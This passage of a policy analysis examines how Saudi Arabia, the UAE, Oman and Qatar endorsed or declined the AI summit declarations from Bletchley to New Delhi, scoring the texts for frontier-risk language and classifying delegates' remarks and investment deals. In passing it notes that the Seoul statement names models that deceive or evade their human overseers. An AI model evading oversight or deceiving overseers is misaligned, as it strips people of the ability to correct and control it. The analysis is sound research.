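The wording faded even though people still expected powerful AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contrasted the mild New Delhi declaration with technology executives' forecasts at the summit, where Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reported that participants often discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at side events,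 while political and industry leaders largely avoided them in the main public sessions. DGA is an advisory firm writing for business clients, but its account fits what Mark Brakel said about conversations in the corridors.

The scientific work also continued. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UK's minister for AI looked forward to the report being showcased at the New Delhi summit. Governments could endorse a declaration that omitted the word "safety" in the same week that they received a detailed report on AI safety.

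### The scores beside the Gulf endorsements

The UAE endorsed all four texts, Saudi Arabia all except the Paris statement, and Oman only the 2026 New Delhi Declaration. Half of these eight endorsements are on texts that score zero. The New Delhi Declaration has the most Gulf endorsements, three, but contains none of the six elements, while the text with all six has two endorsements. Counting endorsements alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Gulf support for frontier-risk language peaked in 2026.

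The UAE's signatures are a particularly poor guide to its view of severe risks. It signed regardless of the wording, endorsing texts that score 3½, 6, 0 and 0.

Still, the Seoul score shows that Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed more than bland declarations. The Seoul statement has the most detailed wording on severe risk in the series, including parts on biological weapons and on models that deceive their overseers. But it also has long passages on innovation, small businesses, skills and help for developing countries, and either government could have signed mainly for those.

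### Wording and substance

A critic could fairly object that governments can score well on this test by choosing the right words, whether or not they act. Several academics made a similar complaint about the first summit in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. The philosopher Carissa Véliz feared that only a "toothless and vague declaration" would remain, and Keegan McBride, who lectures on AI and government, thought it unlikely to amount to much.

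The test can also miss substance. Robert Trager, one of the more positive contributors to the Oxford collection, praised the new safety institutes and the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was to lead. Neither is in the Bletchley Declaration, so neither affects its score. According to Singh and colleagues, a working group at New Delhi proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluating AI systems in developing countries. DGA Group reported that negotiators changed the name to "Trusted AI Commons". They had changed it by 10 February, since the new name is in the draft that the Council of the EU circulated. If the commons still contains the same tools, a word search records the loss of the word "safety" even though little has changed.

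However, governments themselves treat the wording as important. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained in a letter to another member of the House of Lords why the UK had refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain "agreed with much" of it and had signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, but declined this one because it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. By the government's own account, it objected largely to what the statement left out. British officials may have had other motives, such as staying close to Washington, but they thought an omission was a credible reason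 to give in public.

The renaming of the Commons supports the same point. If "safety" and "trusted" were interchangeable, nobody would have needed to negotiate the change.

Wording also determines what outsiders can check later. The Seoul ministers set themselves a task and a deadline, so anyone could ask in Paris what had become of the thresholds. The New Delhi text gives outsiders nothing similar to check on severe risk. The test measures how much the Gulf signatories agreed to on paper, so a high score is not evidence that a government acted. Showing whether they took part in the threshold and testing work requires separate evidence.

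### Did the early texts neglect present harms?

Some critics would instead reject the scoring because they thought the early summits paid too much attention to frontier risk. Two days before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter accusing the organisers of sidelining the workers and communities most affected by AI. The groups wanted attention to threats "in the here and now" (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). Civil society participants at the summit made a related appeal in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, citing algorithms that influence workers' pay and systems that decide who receives social benefits.

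Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in the Oxford collection that researchers had spent a decade developing answers to such problems, and that a summit on frontier AI effectively ignored them. Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, called the emphasis on long-term risks "dangerous" because it distracted from surveillance that was already hurting marginalised people.

This criticism is largely right about the Bletchley agenda, since the hosts had deliberately left bias and misinformation to other forums, but it is less accurate about the declaration. Before turning to frontier AI, the signatories acknowledged "significant risks" in everyday areas such as housing, employment and justice. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and data protection among the issues to address and called all of them "critically important". John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics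 in AI, complained that they had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The critics still have a point about proportion, because only frontier risk received an agenda for further work.

A second word search, for "bias", "privacy" and "human rights", finds four uses at Bletchley, three in the Seoul ministers' statement, three in Paris and none in New Delhi. If frontier risk had been crowding out present harms, the later texts should have covered those harms more fully. The Paris text, which had already dropped frontier-risk language, does add gender equality, consumer protection and the effects of AI on jobs. But as Transformer observed of the draft, its response to the effects on workers and energy use went no further than "observatories" to study them.

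Critics who focus on present harms were also dissatisfied with the New Delhi Declaration. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that it was "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today. She took the wide endorsement, and the American signature in particular, as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on severe risks, was slightly more positive. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build binding legal commitments on them.

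Singh and colleagues offer a better defence of the New Delhi text, that its subject is development. They argue that earlier summits had neglected how AI reaches poorer populations and who controls the computing power, data and models it depends on. The declaration covers access to AI resources, training for workers and energy use. These are serious matters, and a low score on frontier risk is not a criticism of them. But it does mean that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman endorsed a text about spreading AI, with almost nothing in it about containing its dangers.

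## What Gulf delegations said, whom they met and what they announced

Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed detailed wording in Seoul on biological weapons and on models that escape human control. Their delegates' public remarks are much vaguer. The table below has eleven remarks that Gulf officials or governments made at the summits or within about a month of one, and none mentions a severe risk from frontier AI. Eight are about safety, responsibility or governance in general, and three are only about opportunity and access.

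| Occasion | Speaker | Subject | Form of the record | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dubai, October 2023 | Omar Al Olama, UAE | Preventing a "big catastrophe" | Press report | Safety in general |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, Saudi Arabia | International controls on AI | State agency's summary | Safety in general |
| Abu Dhabi, November 2023 | Al Olama | The cost of overregulation | Press report | Opportunity and access |
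| New Delhi, February 2026 | Al-Ghamdi | Skills, data centres, governance | Transcript | Safety in general |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Saeed Al Mawali, Oman | Oman's policy on safe and ethical AI | Transcript | Safety in general |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Al Olama | Nuclear talks as a model; gradual restriction | Transcript | Safety in general |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Al Olama | Generalist workers, open-source AI | Press report | Opportunity and access |
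| New Delhi, February 2026 | Al Olama | Hosting the 2028 summit | State agency's summary | Safety in general |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, UAE | Global governance frameworks | Government's summary | Safety in general |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Abdulrahman Habib, Saudi Arabia | Responsible and ethical use | Press report | Safety in general |
| After New Delhi, 2026 | Saudi government | How the declaration fits Saudi economic plans | Press report | Opportunity and access |

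Each remark gets the highest class that any part of it reaches, so a speech about data centres with one sentence on responsible AI counts as "safety in general". Even under this lenient rule, no remark reaches the top class.

The column on the form of the record matters as much as the class. The record is vague partly because only some of what delegates said was written down. All three transcripts come from New Delhi, where the host had organised the programme around people, planet and progress. Saudi and Emirati delegates may have talked about severe risks at length in 2023 and 2024, when they endorsed texts about them, but there appears to be no public transcript of what they said.

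### Bletchley: four meetings and a missing speech

Al-Ghamdi, the president of SDAIA, represented Saudi Arabia at Bletchley, and Al Olama represented the UAE.

Al-Ghamdi's second day is better documented than his first. He held four meetings on the sidelines, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which drew on the Saudi state news agency SPA. He discussed British-Saudi cooperation and the declaration with Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI and intellectual property. He and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, discussed the UN's development goals and UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. He also met Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, to discuss working together on technology under Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to diversify the economy.

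The fourth meeting is the most interesting for frontier risk. Al-Ghamdi and Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, discussed how to deal with advanced AI "within a framework of international controls". "Controls" is stronger than "cooperation" and suggests enforced limits. But SPA did not attribute the idea to either of them. Either could have raised it without the other agreeing, and a translator may have chosen "controls" for something closer to "rules". I think the report is fair evidence that the Saudi government didn't mind being seen discussing controls, but weak evidence that it wanted them.

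Arab News also wrote of "potentially catastrophic risks" when explaining what the signatories had agreed. This is the newspaper's account of the declaration, so it isn't evidence of Al-Ghamdi's view.

A Reuters photograph reproduced by the Atlantic Council shows Al Olama speaking at the summit on 1 November. Duncan's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* includes a picture of him with Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Neither source reports what he said, and no transcript seems to exist.

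Even direct quotations from Bletchley may not give the named speaker's own opinion. McElroy (2023), in *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats*, a round-up for an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed remarks from five participants, none of them from the Gulf. The passage under Teo's name raises the possibility of a pause in some frontier development, which is far stronger than anything on record from a Gulf delegate. But McElroy introduced the passages as summaries of the panels, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023) is a collection of points that officials discussed with the person chairing each session. The quotation may therefore summarise what several participants said, and a summary like this could include a Saudi or Emirati contribution without identifying it.

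Journalists did report some of what Al Olama said just before and just after the summit. Three weeks before it, at a conference on generative AI in Dubai, he said it was critical to address the risks now to prevent a "big catastrophe" (Cabral, 2023, *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*). A generous reader could move this statement up to the top class, but the phrase doesn't name a harm and could refer to an engineered pandemic, a collapse in employment or a flood of fake videos.

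Seven weeks later, at a business conference in Abu Dhabi, he shifted his emphasis and warned that governments risked grave and lasting consequences if they overregulated AI. He compared overregulation to the way calligraphers kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years (Hetzner, 2023, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*).

The two warnings are compatible, because a minister can want early rules against a catastrophe and few rules on everything else. But a researcher who finds only one of them will describe Al Olama as either a safety advocate or an opponent of regulation. He gave both warnings at events outside the summit, so neither is evidence of what he told the other governments at Bletchley.

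### Seoul: a worked example

Al-Ghamdi represented Saudi Arabia again in Seoul. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024) leaves out much of the summit text.

The report names Al-Ghamdi as the Saudi representative and then describes the joint statement, without attributing any opinion to him. The phrase "significant risks" is the newspaper's description of what 27 countries and the EU agreed, so it would be wrong to write that "Saudi Arabia warned of significant risks in Seoul".

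The newspaper referred to "significant risks", whereas the ministers' statement described severe risks and gave examples, including models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The newspaper's "leading-edge AI technologies" are presumably frontier models, perhaps because the term was translated into Arabic and back. The newspaper also reported that the countries would assess the risks, but omitted their plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit.

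The newspaper covered the parts on opportunity much more fully. It listed AI in public services, support for small businesses, start-ups and universities, and the use of AI against climate change, disease and shortages of food and energy. A reader relying only on the newspaper's report would score the Seoul statement near zero on frontier risk, but it has the highest score of the four.

I don't think the evidence shows that Saudi officials wanted to hide the language on weapons. Short news reports in every country leave out details, and six months earlier Arab News had kept the word "catastrophic" in its report on Bletchley. But a state agency's or newspaper's summary can't be used in place of the text to argue that a state backed the language more or less strongly. Saudi Arabia accepted more in Seoul than its press reported, and the press report isn't evidence of how keen it was.

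The Emirati representative in Seoul is harder to identify because the ministers' statement lists only countries. The next place to check is the list of participants that comes with the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024), though the equivalent list for Bletchley gave only organisations.

Qatar also sent a minister to Seoul, although it is missing from the ministers' statement. According to *Qatar Participates in Global Forum on AI Safety* (2024), published by Qatar's communications ministry (MCIT), the minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, led a delegation to a forum on AI safety there on 21 and 22 May, the same days as the summit. The forum's theme referred to the AI Safety Summit, meaning Bletchley, so the two events were evidently connected. Al Mannai joined ministers and senior officials from other countries for a roundtable on sharing the benefits of AI and making its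 governance more inclusive, and met Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister.

The ministry did not say that Al Mannai took part in the ministers' session that produced the statement. He most likely attended only the wider forum, in which case Qatar may never have had the chance to endorse the statement. The ministry's account describes the event and its themes without mentioning severe risks, but it does not quote Al Mannai, so there is no remark to classify.

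### Paris: the data-centre agreement

The largest Gulf announcement connected with any of the summits came four days before the Paris summit opened. On 6 February 2025 Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, signed an AI agreement between France and the UAE at the Élysée Palace. President Macron and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, watched the signing.

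The plan was for an AI "campus" in France around a data centre with a capacity of up to one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The French presidency put the investment at around €30 billion to €50 billion, according to This is Beirut's *UAE to Invest Up to 50 Billion Euros in France* (2025). An AFP report in Fortune, *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025), also used euros, but a Reuters report in AGBI, *UAE and France to invest up to $50bn in AI data centre* (2025), gave the same numbers in dollars. The euro figures are probably right because they match the presidency's quoted words. The two currencies were close in value at the time, so the discrepancy is small compared with the estimate's €20 billion range.

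Reuters called the agreement a framework accord, which is a statement of intent rather than a contract to spend the money. A more definite project followed on 19 May 2025, when the Emirati AI investment fund MGX announced a joint venture with the French national investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. Akin Gump's *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe’s Largest AI Data* (2025), a law firm's note, gives a reported investment of €8.5 billion for a campus near Paris, with the first phase due to open in 2028. That is less than a third of the lower figure from February. More money may follow, but any single figure for Emirati investment in French AI depends on which announcement it comes from.

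The law firm also places the alliance "at" the AI Action Summit, but it was signed several days earlier. The ceremony is evidence of the investment. Sheikh Mohamed's presence in Paris on 6 February doesn't show who led the Emirati delegation at the summit on 10 and 11 February. Its leader still needs to be confirmed, as does whether Saudi Arabia sent a delegation. Reports that the Emirati and Saudi state news agencies published that week should settle both questions.

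The UAE's state agency covered the joint statement. In the version printed in Aletihad, the agency quoted a spokesman for the British prime minister on why Britain hadn't signed and reported Macron's closing remarks on balancing regulation with innovation, but it quoted no Emirati. It also described the statement's call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a new observatory for the energy that AI uses and an alliance of companies for sustainable AI, all of which came from the hosts. Although the article came from the Emirati state agency and mentions "safe" AI, it contains no Emirati views.

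### New Delhi: Saudi Arabia and Oman in their own words

New Delhi is the first summit where readers can check Gulf speeches directly. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) includes a transcript of the 19 February session at which ministers gave short national statements. The transcript has many errors (for example, "Humane" for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company), but the speeches are easy enough to follow.

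Al-Ghamdi, who led the Saudi delegation, described three pillars of the kingdom's AI policy. The first was people, for which he cited SAMAI, a training programme that had reached more than 1.2 million Saudis within a year. The second was infrastructure, for which he cited Humain's investment in data centres, a government data centre called Hexagon that had opened the month before, and Allam, an Arabic language model. The third was governance, so that AI would grow "securely, transparently, and with public trust".

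Frontier risk would have appeared in the third pillar, governance, if he had wanted to raise it. He described two indices, one for data and one for AI, that track how ready more than 200 government bodies are. Such indices can measure whether a ministry is able to use AI, but not whether a model is dangerous. The speech is in the middle class because of a few phrases, and the rest of it is about building and using AI.

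Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026) carries a report of the same speech from SPA, the state news agency, which can be checked against the transcript. The report is accurate about the three pillars and their order. But it quotes Al-Ghamdi as saying that the first pillar "focuses on building human capacity and enhancing readiness", and the transcript has no similar sentence. He introduced the pillar as "people as the core of our ambition". The report also changes the "reliable" national capability in the transcript to a "trusted" one. SPA probably translated the speech into Arabic and then back into English. The meaning survived, but wording can change easily in such reports, so arguments that rest on a single word, such as "controls" at Bletchley, need caution.

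The format does not fully explain the silence on severe risks. In the same session, Teo announced that Singapore would host a second international meeting on priorities for AI safety research, and Canada's AI minister announced support for LawZero, an effort led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to build AI that can police other AI. Al-Ghamdi could have said something similar. But the Saudi speech was ordinary for the session, as many non-Gulf ministers also kept to AI's opportunities. New Zealand's science minister, whose government had endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement in May 2024, wanted to move away from conversations "focused on theory and risk alone".

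Oman's minister of transport, communications and information technology, Saeed Al Mawali, spoke in the same session, which confirms Oman's attendance in New Delhi, previously inferred from its endorsement. He described AI projects in justice, education and procurement, and a national policy for the safe and ethical use of AI systems. He twice mentioned "human oversight", meaning officials who check the output of a government system, for example before it awards a contract. The Seoul ministers had used the same phrase for something that a dangerous model might evade. The administrative oversight Al Mawali described belongs in the middle class.

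The other Saudi remarks were similar. At a session on a new global network of AI research institutions, Abdulrahman Habib, SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer, called for international efforts to ensure responsible and ethical use of AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights responsible leadership at AI Impact Summit in India* (2026). When the Saudi government endorsed the declaration, it said the declaration's principles matched the aims of Vision 2030, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030* (2026). This economic rationale is the closest Saudi Arabia came to stating a reason for signing any of the texts.

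Al-Ghamdi also met Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. Alriyadh Daily's *Indian Prime Minister, SDAIA President Discuss AI Cooperation* (2026), again from SPA, says they discussed exchanging knowledge and expertise.

The most concrete Saudi announcement was that the kingdom had joined the Global Partnership on AI, becoming the first Arab country among its 46 members (Alriyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia Concludes Landmark Participation in India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). At the time of the Bletchley summit, it belonged to none of the older AI diplomacy groups. Joining one is a sign that the kingdom wants a permanent place in these discussions, but it doesn't show what position it will take on severe risks.

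### New Delhi: the Emirati delegation

The UAE sent a more senior delegation. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, led it on behalf of his father, the president, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi arrives* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy 8 exaflop AI supercomputer in India* lists among the members Al Olama, the presidential adviser Faisal Al Bannai, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who signed the French data-centre agreement.

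The Crown Prince probably didn't give a speech. Emirati media would normally lead with a crown prince's speech, but the headline of Aletihad's *On behalf of the UAE President, Abu Dhabi Crown Prince attends opening* (2026) is about him attending the opening session, which Modi chaired.

His meetings are better documented. Besides Modi, he met Macron, as *H.H. Sheikh Khaled concludes visit to India's AI Impact Summit* reported, and Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* mentions the importance of international efforts towards global AI governance frameworks. Like the Saudi report on the Dutch meeting, it doesn't make clear who raised this.

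Al Olama's panel discussion is the best source on Emirati thinking, because he answered questions at some length. Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026) has the transcript. The other panellists were Costa Rica's technology minister and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House. Samir Saran of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, moderated.

Asked about partnerships in a polarised world, Al Olama argued that the world needs a convener. He thought very powerful AI systems had changed the conversation and that governments were now more inclined to keep to their own camps. He said that even at the height of the Cold War, governments had talked about nuclear proliferation and "the danger of nuclear weapons", and countries like Switzerland had hosted those talks. The UAE, he suggested, could play that role for AI and bring in countries that were missing from smaller groups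 such as the G20.

I put this remark in the middle class because the danger the minister named was nuclear weapons. He didn't say what AI might do, and his conclusion was about who should host the talks. Someone could reasonably put it in the top class, since no other Gulf remark comes closer to frontier-risk language, and a minister who compares AI diplomacy with nuclear diplomacy presumably thinks something serious is at stake.

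Asked about regulation, he recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, one European country banned it, while the UAE's cabinet decided in the same month to get as many people as possible to use it. He said the government had judged that the tool would be a net benefit. If harms emerged, it would respond with "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100". He added that countries of the UAE's size can't bully large companies and have to cooperate with them.

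This is a reasonable policy for a chatbot. If students use it to cheat, a government can tighten the rules a little at a time and see what happens. The policy works much less well for the risks in the Seoul statement, because a government can't wait for a model to help someone release a pathogen and then restrict it gradually. The Seoul ministers planned thresholds so that governments would decide in advance what was too dangerous. Al Olama also called for continuous and proactive assessment, which could include testing for dangerous abilities before release. His examples were ChatGPT and social media, so he may not have had severe risks in mind, but he had the chance to make an exception for them and didn't.

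The page also has a useful warning about summaries. In its own overview of the panel, Digital Watch reported that all three speakers agreed on the need to balance safety with the pace of technology. In the transcript, none of the three uses the word "safety". Saran does, in a question. A researcher who relied on the overview would credit the UAE's minister with a position on safety that came from the moderator. (An automatic transcript can lose a word, but it is unlikely to have lost this one from three people.)

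Al Olama's other remarks in New Delhi were about opportunity. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that AI would favour generalists over specialists, and he praised Modi for promoting transparent and open-source AI (NDTV's *UAE Backs India's Transparent AI Push At Delhi Summit*). That praise is consistent with the UAE's open release of its Falcon models.

The main Emirati deal was for a supercomputer in India. According to *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (2026), published by the Indian prime minister's office (PMIndia), the two sides had finalised a term sheet, an outline of the main terms that precedes a full contract. The parties are G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre. Public bodies and private companies in India will both have access. Middle East AI News gives the size as eight exaflops,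 or eight billion billion calculations a second, and notes that there was no timetable. Neither account gives a price.

The leaders of India and the UAE announced the supercomputer at the summit, but they had first announced it a month earlier, on 19 January, when the UAE's president visited India.

G42 also signed a preliminary agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells tools for governing AI systems. According to The National, the two will work on risk monitoring, policy design and training for governments and businesses, partly to counter bias. It is the only Gulf deal from the summits that explicitly covers risk, though the risks seem to come from ordinary business use.

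### The UAE as host in 2028

Three governments have confirmed that the UAE will host the 2028 summit. The UAE announced it, Modi's office recorded that the UAE would host after Switzerland, and Parmelin confirmed it to reporters in New Delhi. The evidence that the UAE will also co-chair the 2027 summit is weaker, because the term "co-chair" comes from the UAE. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, Parmelin said that Switzerland would work closely with the UAE as a partner. The Abu Dhabi Media Office itself wrote of Switzerland's "interest in partnering", so it is safer to describe the UAE as a partner for Geneva and the host for 2028.

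Parmelin said that Geneva would focus on AI and international law, with an emphasis on rules that all countries could accept. The Emirati plans are less specific. In the state agency's report, published by Sharjah 24, Al Olama stressed dialogue among governments and the responsible adoption of AI. The report also mentions "alignment with human values and ethical principles". Governments at Bletchley used "alignment" when describing the danger of losing control of a model, but this report lists it alongside innovation policy and global standards, and it means little more than good conduct.

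The Gulf states' wish to convene summits may explain more of their record than any view on risk does. A government that wants every country to attend its summit has good reason to sign whatever the previous hosts have written and to avoid strong opinions about its content. That would fit the UAE's endorsement of four very different texts and Al Olama's choice of Switzerland as a model.

### Did investment displace safety?

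Deals became more prominent at the summits as the language on severe risk disappeared. Policymakers told Nolan that Paris had started a shift from governance to commerce, and that New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The UAE brought a very large investment to Paris and a supercomputer to New Delhi, which could be read as a sign that Gulf money helped to push safety off the agenda.

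The Indian account of Modi's meeting with Sheikh Khaled suggests that the two leaders spent their limited time at the summit on business. It covers trade, defence, health, space, nuclear energy, the supercomputer and an Abu Dhabi insurer's new office in Gujarat, but does not mention AI safety.

The timing doesn't settle the matter. In Paris the safety paragraph already had its final wording in the draft of 30 January, a week before the data-centre agreement. But a project worth tens of billions takes longer than a week to negotiate, so the French drafters could have known it was coming. In India the deal came first. The supercomputer was announced on 19 January, and the leaked draft is dated 10 February.

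In New Delhi, the amounts are a bigger problem for the theory that Gulf money changed the character of the summit, because most of the money was Indian and American. India's IT minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion and $100 billion over longer periods, and American companies promised billions more.

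Governments can also promote investment and support safety language at the same time. Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the same year that the UAE endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement. In New Delhi, Teo spoke about a billion-dollar research programme and the safety research meeting in the same speech.

The deals are good evidence of the Gulf governments' priorities, but little evidence that they opposed anything in the texts. Evidence of opposition would be something like a delegate's request to delete a sentence, or a contract condition about a declaration's wording. The deals do affect how much weight an endorsement deserves, though. The UAE had just agreed to help finance a giant data centre in France, so refusing Macron's statement a few days later would have been awkward. Its signature in Paris may have been a courtesy to a business partner, and it would probably have signed a text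 with stronger safety language just as readily.

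## How to tell whether a Gulf delegation resisted frontier-risk language

A government that dislikes a sentence in a summit text can ask the host to delete it, sign with a stated reservation, or refuse to sign and say why. Its officials can also complain to someone who later talks to a journalist. Any of these would be evidence of resistance. A missing signature alone would not be, because it doesn't show which sentence the government objected to, or whether it objected to any.

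Saudi Arabia's absence from the Paris statement is hard to interpret. It initially looks like resistance because the country had signed the main text at Bletchley and the ministers' text in Seoul.

### Looking for evidence of resistance

A researcher needs at least two versions of a text to find a deletion. Three are available for the Paris AI Action Summit statement: the draft that leaked on 30 January 2025, the version the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February, and the final text. Between the last two, the drafters replaced a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" with one taking note of discussions in international forums. They also added footnotes, one of which names the nine founders of a platform for public-interest AI. They did not change the safety paragraph, so nobody got risk language removed in those last few days. Somebody may have had it removed before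 30 January, from drafts that are not public. The New Delhi draft also matches its final text in substance, and no public drafts exist for Bletchley and Seoul.

Recorded reservations are common in other forums. When G20 finance ministers met in Bengaluru in February 2023, the host's summary had a footnote saying that Russia and China had not agreed to two paragraphs. The AI summit texts contain no reservations from any Gulf state, but this absence is weak evidence of agreement because the summits have no formal procedure for recording reservations.

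Britain, for example, publicly explained its refusal to sign in Paris, though with little detail at first. On the day, the prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. Britain later added that the text was too thin on global governance and national security. The United States did not immediately give a reason. Reports such as *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) set the refusal beside Vice President Vance's warning about "excessive regulation", so the American motive is more of an inference than the British one. The Saudi government appears to have given no explanation.

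The remaining source of evidence is reports from the negotiations. CSIS discussed the British and American refusals but not the Saudi absence. It is still an open question whether any Gulf delegation resisted frontier-risk language at Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi. A negotiator's recollections or a leaked set of comments could settle it.

### Why was Saudi Arabia missing from the Paris list?

Saudi Arabia's delegation was senior enough to agree to the text. The Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025) reports that Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the foreign minister, led the delegation at the opening, with SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, and the Saudi ambassador to France.

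Administrative delay is harder to exclude, because the list stayed open after the event and a few countries seem to have joined late. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. If the Saudi government had only been waiting for approval from Riyadh, its name should have appeared on a later version of the list, but it is on none of the published versions. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, so slow approval could explain why Saudi Arabia was missing on the first day but probably not why it stayed off the list.

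A third explanation is that Saudi Arabia followed Washington. If so, Saudi officials would probably have repeated American complaints about multilateralism and inclusivity, or avoided international bodies on AI. Al-Ghamdi did roughly the opposite on 10 February, when he told a session attended by President Macron that AI could worsen inequality and bias unless policymakers heard diverse perspectives, and offered Saudi help in shaping the Global Partnership on AI (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025)).

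Later Saudi conduct doesn't fit the explanation well either. Prince Faisal spoke on AI at a G20 summit, apparently the one in Johannesburg in November 2025. President Trump boycotted that summit, and his administration had already rejected centralised international control of AI, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. In July 2026 the Saudi communications minister was due to lead a delegation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to that dialogue. The UAE, whose G42 had taken a large investment from Microsoft, signed in Paris even though the United States refused. Saudi Arabia could still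 have quietly deferred to Washington that one time, a few weeks after Trump took office, but nothing in the Saudi record points to it.

The last explanation for not signing is that a government objected to other wording. The AI Action Summit statement calls for a global reflection on AI that covers human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity, and it welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use run with the International Energy Agency. The 7 February version already included all of this. A government that had objected to any of it and failed to get it changed would have had an obvious reason not to sign.

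The Paris list names international law (including human rights law), human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property, in that order. In the passage quoted in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi foreign minister calls for fair access to critical minerals*, Prince Faisal named international law, consumer protection and intellectual property in the same order, but left out human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. The omission is suggestive, but he could have taken his list from another document, and short speeches leave things out.

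Human rights language alone can't explain why Saudi Arabia didn't sign the Paris statement, because it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which also mentions human rights. Gender equality was a newer element. The energy observatory might bother an oil exporter, but the UAE also exports oil and it signed.

An objection to other wording seems the likeliest of the four explanations, though the evidence is thin. The kingdom also had a diplomatic reason to sign, which makes indifference a little less plausible. According to the French Treasury office in Riyadh, a strategic partnership between Macron and the Saudi crown prince, signed in December 2024, covered digital technology and AI. Even so, Saudi officials may just have decided that the statement wasn't worth the trouble.

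### What declining the Paris text would mean

Even if Saudi Arabia declined deliberately, its refusal wouldn't show that it opposed frontier-risk language. The text scores zero for such language. It doesn't mention biological weapons, for example, and the only risk it names is to information integrity. Britain declined partly because the text did too little on security, so a missing signature can even mean that a government wanted the text to go further.

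The other two texts allow a rough test. The table lists the choices we would expect from a government that strongly supported or strongly opposed frontier-risk language.

| Saudi attitude | Seoul ministers' statement (score 6) | Paris statement (score 0) | New Delhi Declaration (score 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed to frontier-risk language | Decline | Sign | Sign |
| Unwilling to sign without it | Sign | Decline | Decline |
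| *What Saudi Arabia did* | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

Opposition to frontier-risk language explains only one of Saudi Arabia's three choices. It doesn't explain the two that matter most, because Saudi Arabia accepted the strongest text in the series and didn't sign one that contained nothing to resist. The British-style explanation fits two of the choices, but not the one in New Delhi.

The remaining explanation is that Saudi Arabia decided on other grounds. This would fit any pattern of signatures, so the fact that it fits this one is little evidence for it. It is the best available explanation mainly because the alternatives explain the signatures poorly.

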